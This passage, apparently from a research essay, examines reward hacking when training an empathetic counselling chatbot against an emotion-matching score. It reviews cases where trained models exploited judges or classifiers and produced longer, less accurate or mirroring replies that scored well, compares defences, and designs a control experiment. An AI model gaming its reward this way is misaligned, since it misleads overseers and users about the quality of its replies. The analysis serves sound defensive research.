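Accuracy's second weakness is that it ignores the size of the differences between scores. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward can train a model arbitrarily slowly if it gives all likely replies nearly the same score. The minimum training time scales as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer. GRPO counteracts this by dividing by the standard deviation, but that also magnifies noise.

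Testing a reward model on unfamiliar data only partly shows whether it will resist exploitation. Wang and colleagues, whose speech synthesizer had learned to add mouth clicks, treat accuracy on unfamiliar recordings as a sign that a classifier will resist exploitation, and in their experiment accuracy and resistance did improve together. But in *Echo-N1*, the judge that the chatbot exploited was more accurate than the other judge, even on unfamiliar replies. The only direct test of a reward is to train a model against it and examine the output.

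### Which defences carry over

A defence against misread emotions can still leave a wrong training target in place. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, using an AI judge that checked each answer against written criteria. A panel of three stronger models checked the same answers, but its verdicts were not used in training.

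With a weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Early in the medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited the model with meeting. By the end, it rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

But the better judge did not fix what the criteria left out. When the panel used the criteria, it preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When it judged the same answers without the criteria, it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for mentioning things, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer and less accurate. Similarly, even with a perfect emotion classifier, DELTA could end up with replies that match the client's emotions very well but that clients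 like less.

| Defence | Against misread emotions | Against a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees the conversation | Helps | Does nothing |
| Yes-or-no reward with a reference reply | Delays exploitation | Removes some pressure to mirror |
| Relevance check | Blocks text that ignores the client | Does nothing |
| Second classifier kept out of training | Reveals the problem | Does nothing |
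| KL penalty | Limits strange text, not fluent habits | Slows the drift |
| Early stopping | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, if people judge quality |

*Echo-N1* supports context most clearly as a defence. To use context, DELTA would need a new text classifier trained on counselling replies that people had labelled in context.

**A yes-or-no reward** has an advantage for similarity that it lacks for general quality. Suppose a counsellor's reply to the student has a similarity of 0.50 to the student's words, and any reply that beats this earns 1:

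| Reply | Similarity | GRPO advantage from the similarity | GRPO advantage from yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | 0.90 | +1.19 | +0.58 |
| Acknowledges feelings, comforts briefly | 0.73 | +0.53 | +0.58 |
| Acknowledges feelings, then comforts | 0.54 | −0.21 | +0.58 |
| Only comforts | 0.21 | −1.50 | −1.73 |

The plain similarity reward favours mirroring and slightly suppresses the third reply. The yes-or-no version treats the first three replies alike, which is much closer to the meaning of "compatible without rigid mirroring". It still suppresses pure comfort, and the outcome depends on whose reply sets the threshold. No one seems to have tried a yes-or-no similarity reward, but it would be an easy change to DELTA.

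A relevance check would stop a reply from earning full reward with one sad sentence followed by the library's opening hours. AI judges are rather poor at grading relevance, and the four that Badawi and colleagues tested had consistency scores of only 0.31 to 0.73. This check is easier, though, because it only needs to catch replies that ignore the client. The judge could be trained as in *Echo-N1*, which swapped the last user message between two conversations so that the judge had to learn to notice when fluent replies no longer fitted.

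A second classifier is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, because they tend to be wrong on the same items. Two classifiers trained on GoEmotions would probably overlap even more. Rephrasing the model's replies is another easy test. In one study of mathematical reasoning, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers reworded the trained model's answers. If DELTA's gain in EAS shrank in the same way while readers saw the same emotions in the reworded replies, the model would have learned to use words that the classifier scores highly.

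**Early stopping** needs a signal from outside the reward. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward was always highest at or near the end, even where the panel's score had peaked long before. They also devised a signal that needs no panel, which compares the probability the model assigns to its own criteria-guided answers with and without the criteria in the prompt. Once that gap stops closing, the model has stopped learning the criteria. The signal peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score in all four main runs. For DELTA, the prompt would have to be something like "match the client's emotions", and the signal would then show when the model had finished learning to match, but not whether matching was helping anyone.

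Developers can also strengthen the classifier. Of the defences here, only the method of Wang and colleagues has succeeded on an emotion classifier in tests with human listeners. However, their synthesizer had a prescribed emotion to produce, so the target was always known. Developers can also retrain the scorer on the policy's latest output. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduces over-optimization but does not eliminate it, and that it brings little further benefit after three rounds.

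### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would train DELTA's reply model several times, changing only the reward:

| Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how the starting model replies |
| EAS, as published | The reward under test |
| EAS with another client's emotions | Shows whether it matters whose emotions the reply matches |
| Random numbers | Shows what training does without any information |
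| Similarity to the therapist's reply | Tests a different target with the same classifier |
| Yes-or-no EAS with a relevance check | Tests the most promising defences |

The third row, the shuffled-user reward, is the most informative control. At each training step, the program would score all four replies against the words, voice and face of a randomly chosen other client. The classifiers and the overall mix of emotions stay the same, but the emotions no longer come from the client the model is answering. The most a model can learn from this reward is the blend of emotions that suits the average client. If people like its replies as much as those of the model trained on the real EAS, the benefit comes from generally emotional language rather than attunement. Most clients in therapy recordings may be sad, in which case another client's emotions would often match by chance, so the test set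 should contain similar numbers of sad, frightened, angry, happy and calm clients.

Language models sometimes improve when trained with random rewards, which makes random rewards a useful control condition. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of one model on identical replies with identical random rewards and got different outcomes, so the effect depends on the model as well as the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes part of the effect of random rewards to changes in how varied the model's output is. DELTA's gain of 1.42 points has no random-reward control for comparison.

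Each condition needs at least five runs with different random seeds. Gupta and Joshi report that in one case, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed. At that rate, a set of three runs would show no collapse one time in eight, and a set of five one time in 32. Training should also continue well beyond the point where DELTA's training stopped, with perhaps ten saved versions of the model per run.

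For every saved version, the researchers would compute the EAS twice, once with DELTA's classifier and once with a classifier trained on different data, and repeat both after rewording the replies. They would also record length, repeated phrases and the variety of conversational moves. Relevance can be tested by showing a reader one reply and four clients' messages and asking which message it answers. If a model has drifted towards stock phrases, readers' accuracy would fall towards the 25% expected from guessing, however warm the replies sound.

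The main outcome should be human preference. Raters would see a client's message and recording with two replies, in random order and without labels, and say which they would rather receive. People with counselling training would separately judge which reply is more appropriate and whether either could do harm. Some raters should also label the emotions in each reply, so the researchers can calculate an EAS without using a classifier on the replies.

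An 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference requires about 200 independent comparisons, and the same chance of detecting a 55–45 preference requires nearly 800. The experts in the study by Badawi and colleagues took five to ten minutes per set of ten replies, which suggests a minute or two per pair. At that rate, comparing two conditions using 800 pairs, with three raters for each pair, would take 40 to 80 hours of work.

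The researchers should write down beforehand how they will interpret the possible results:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| People prefer the EAS model to the starting, shuffled and random models | Matching the client's own emotions helps |
| People like the EAS and shuffled models equally, and both more than the random one | Emotional language helps, whoever it matches |
| EAS rises with DELTA's classifier but not with readers' labels | The model exploits the classifier |
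| EAS rises with readers' labels too, but people prefer the starting model | The target is wrong |
| People prefer the model trained on therapists' replies to the EAS model | Another person's response is a better target than the client's emotions |

Several of these could be true at once, for different clients. The researchers should report results for angry, panicking and elated clients separately, since an average over mostly sad clients could hide harm to the others. Ratings of single replies also don't measure how a client's mood changes over ten exchanges. To measure that, volunteers who are not in crisis would have to talk to the EAS model and the shuffled model, without knowing which is which, and rate their own mood before and after.
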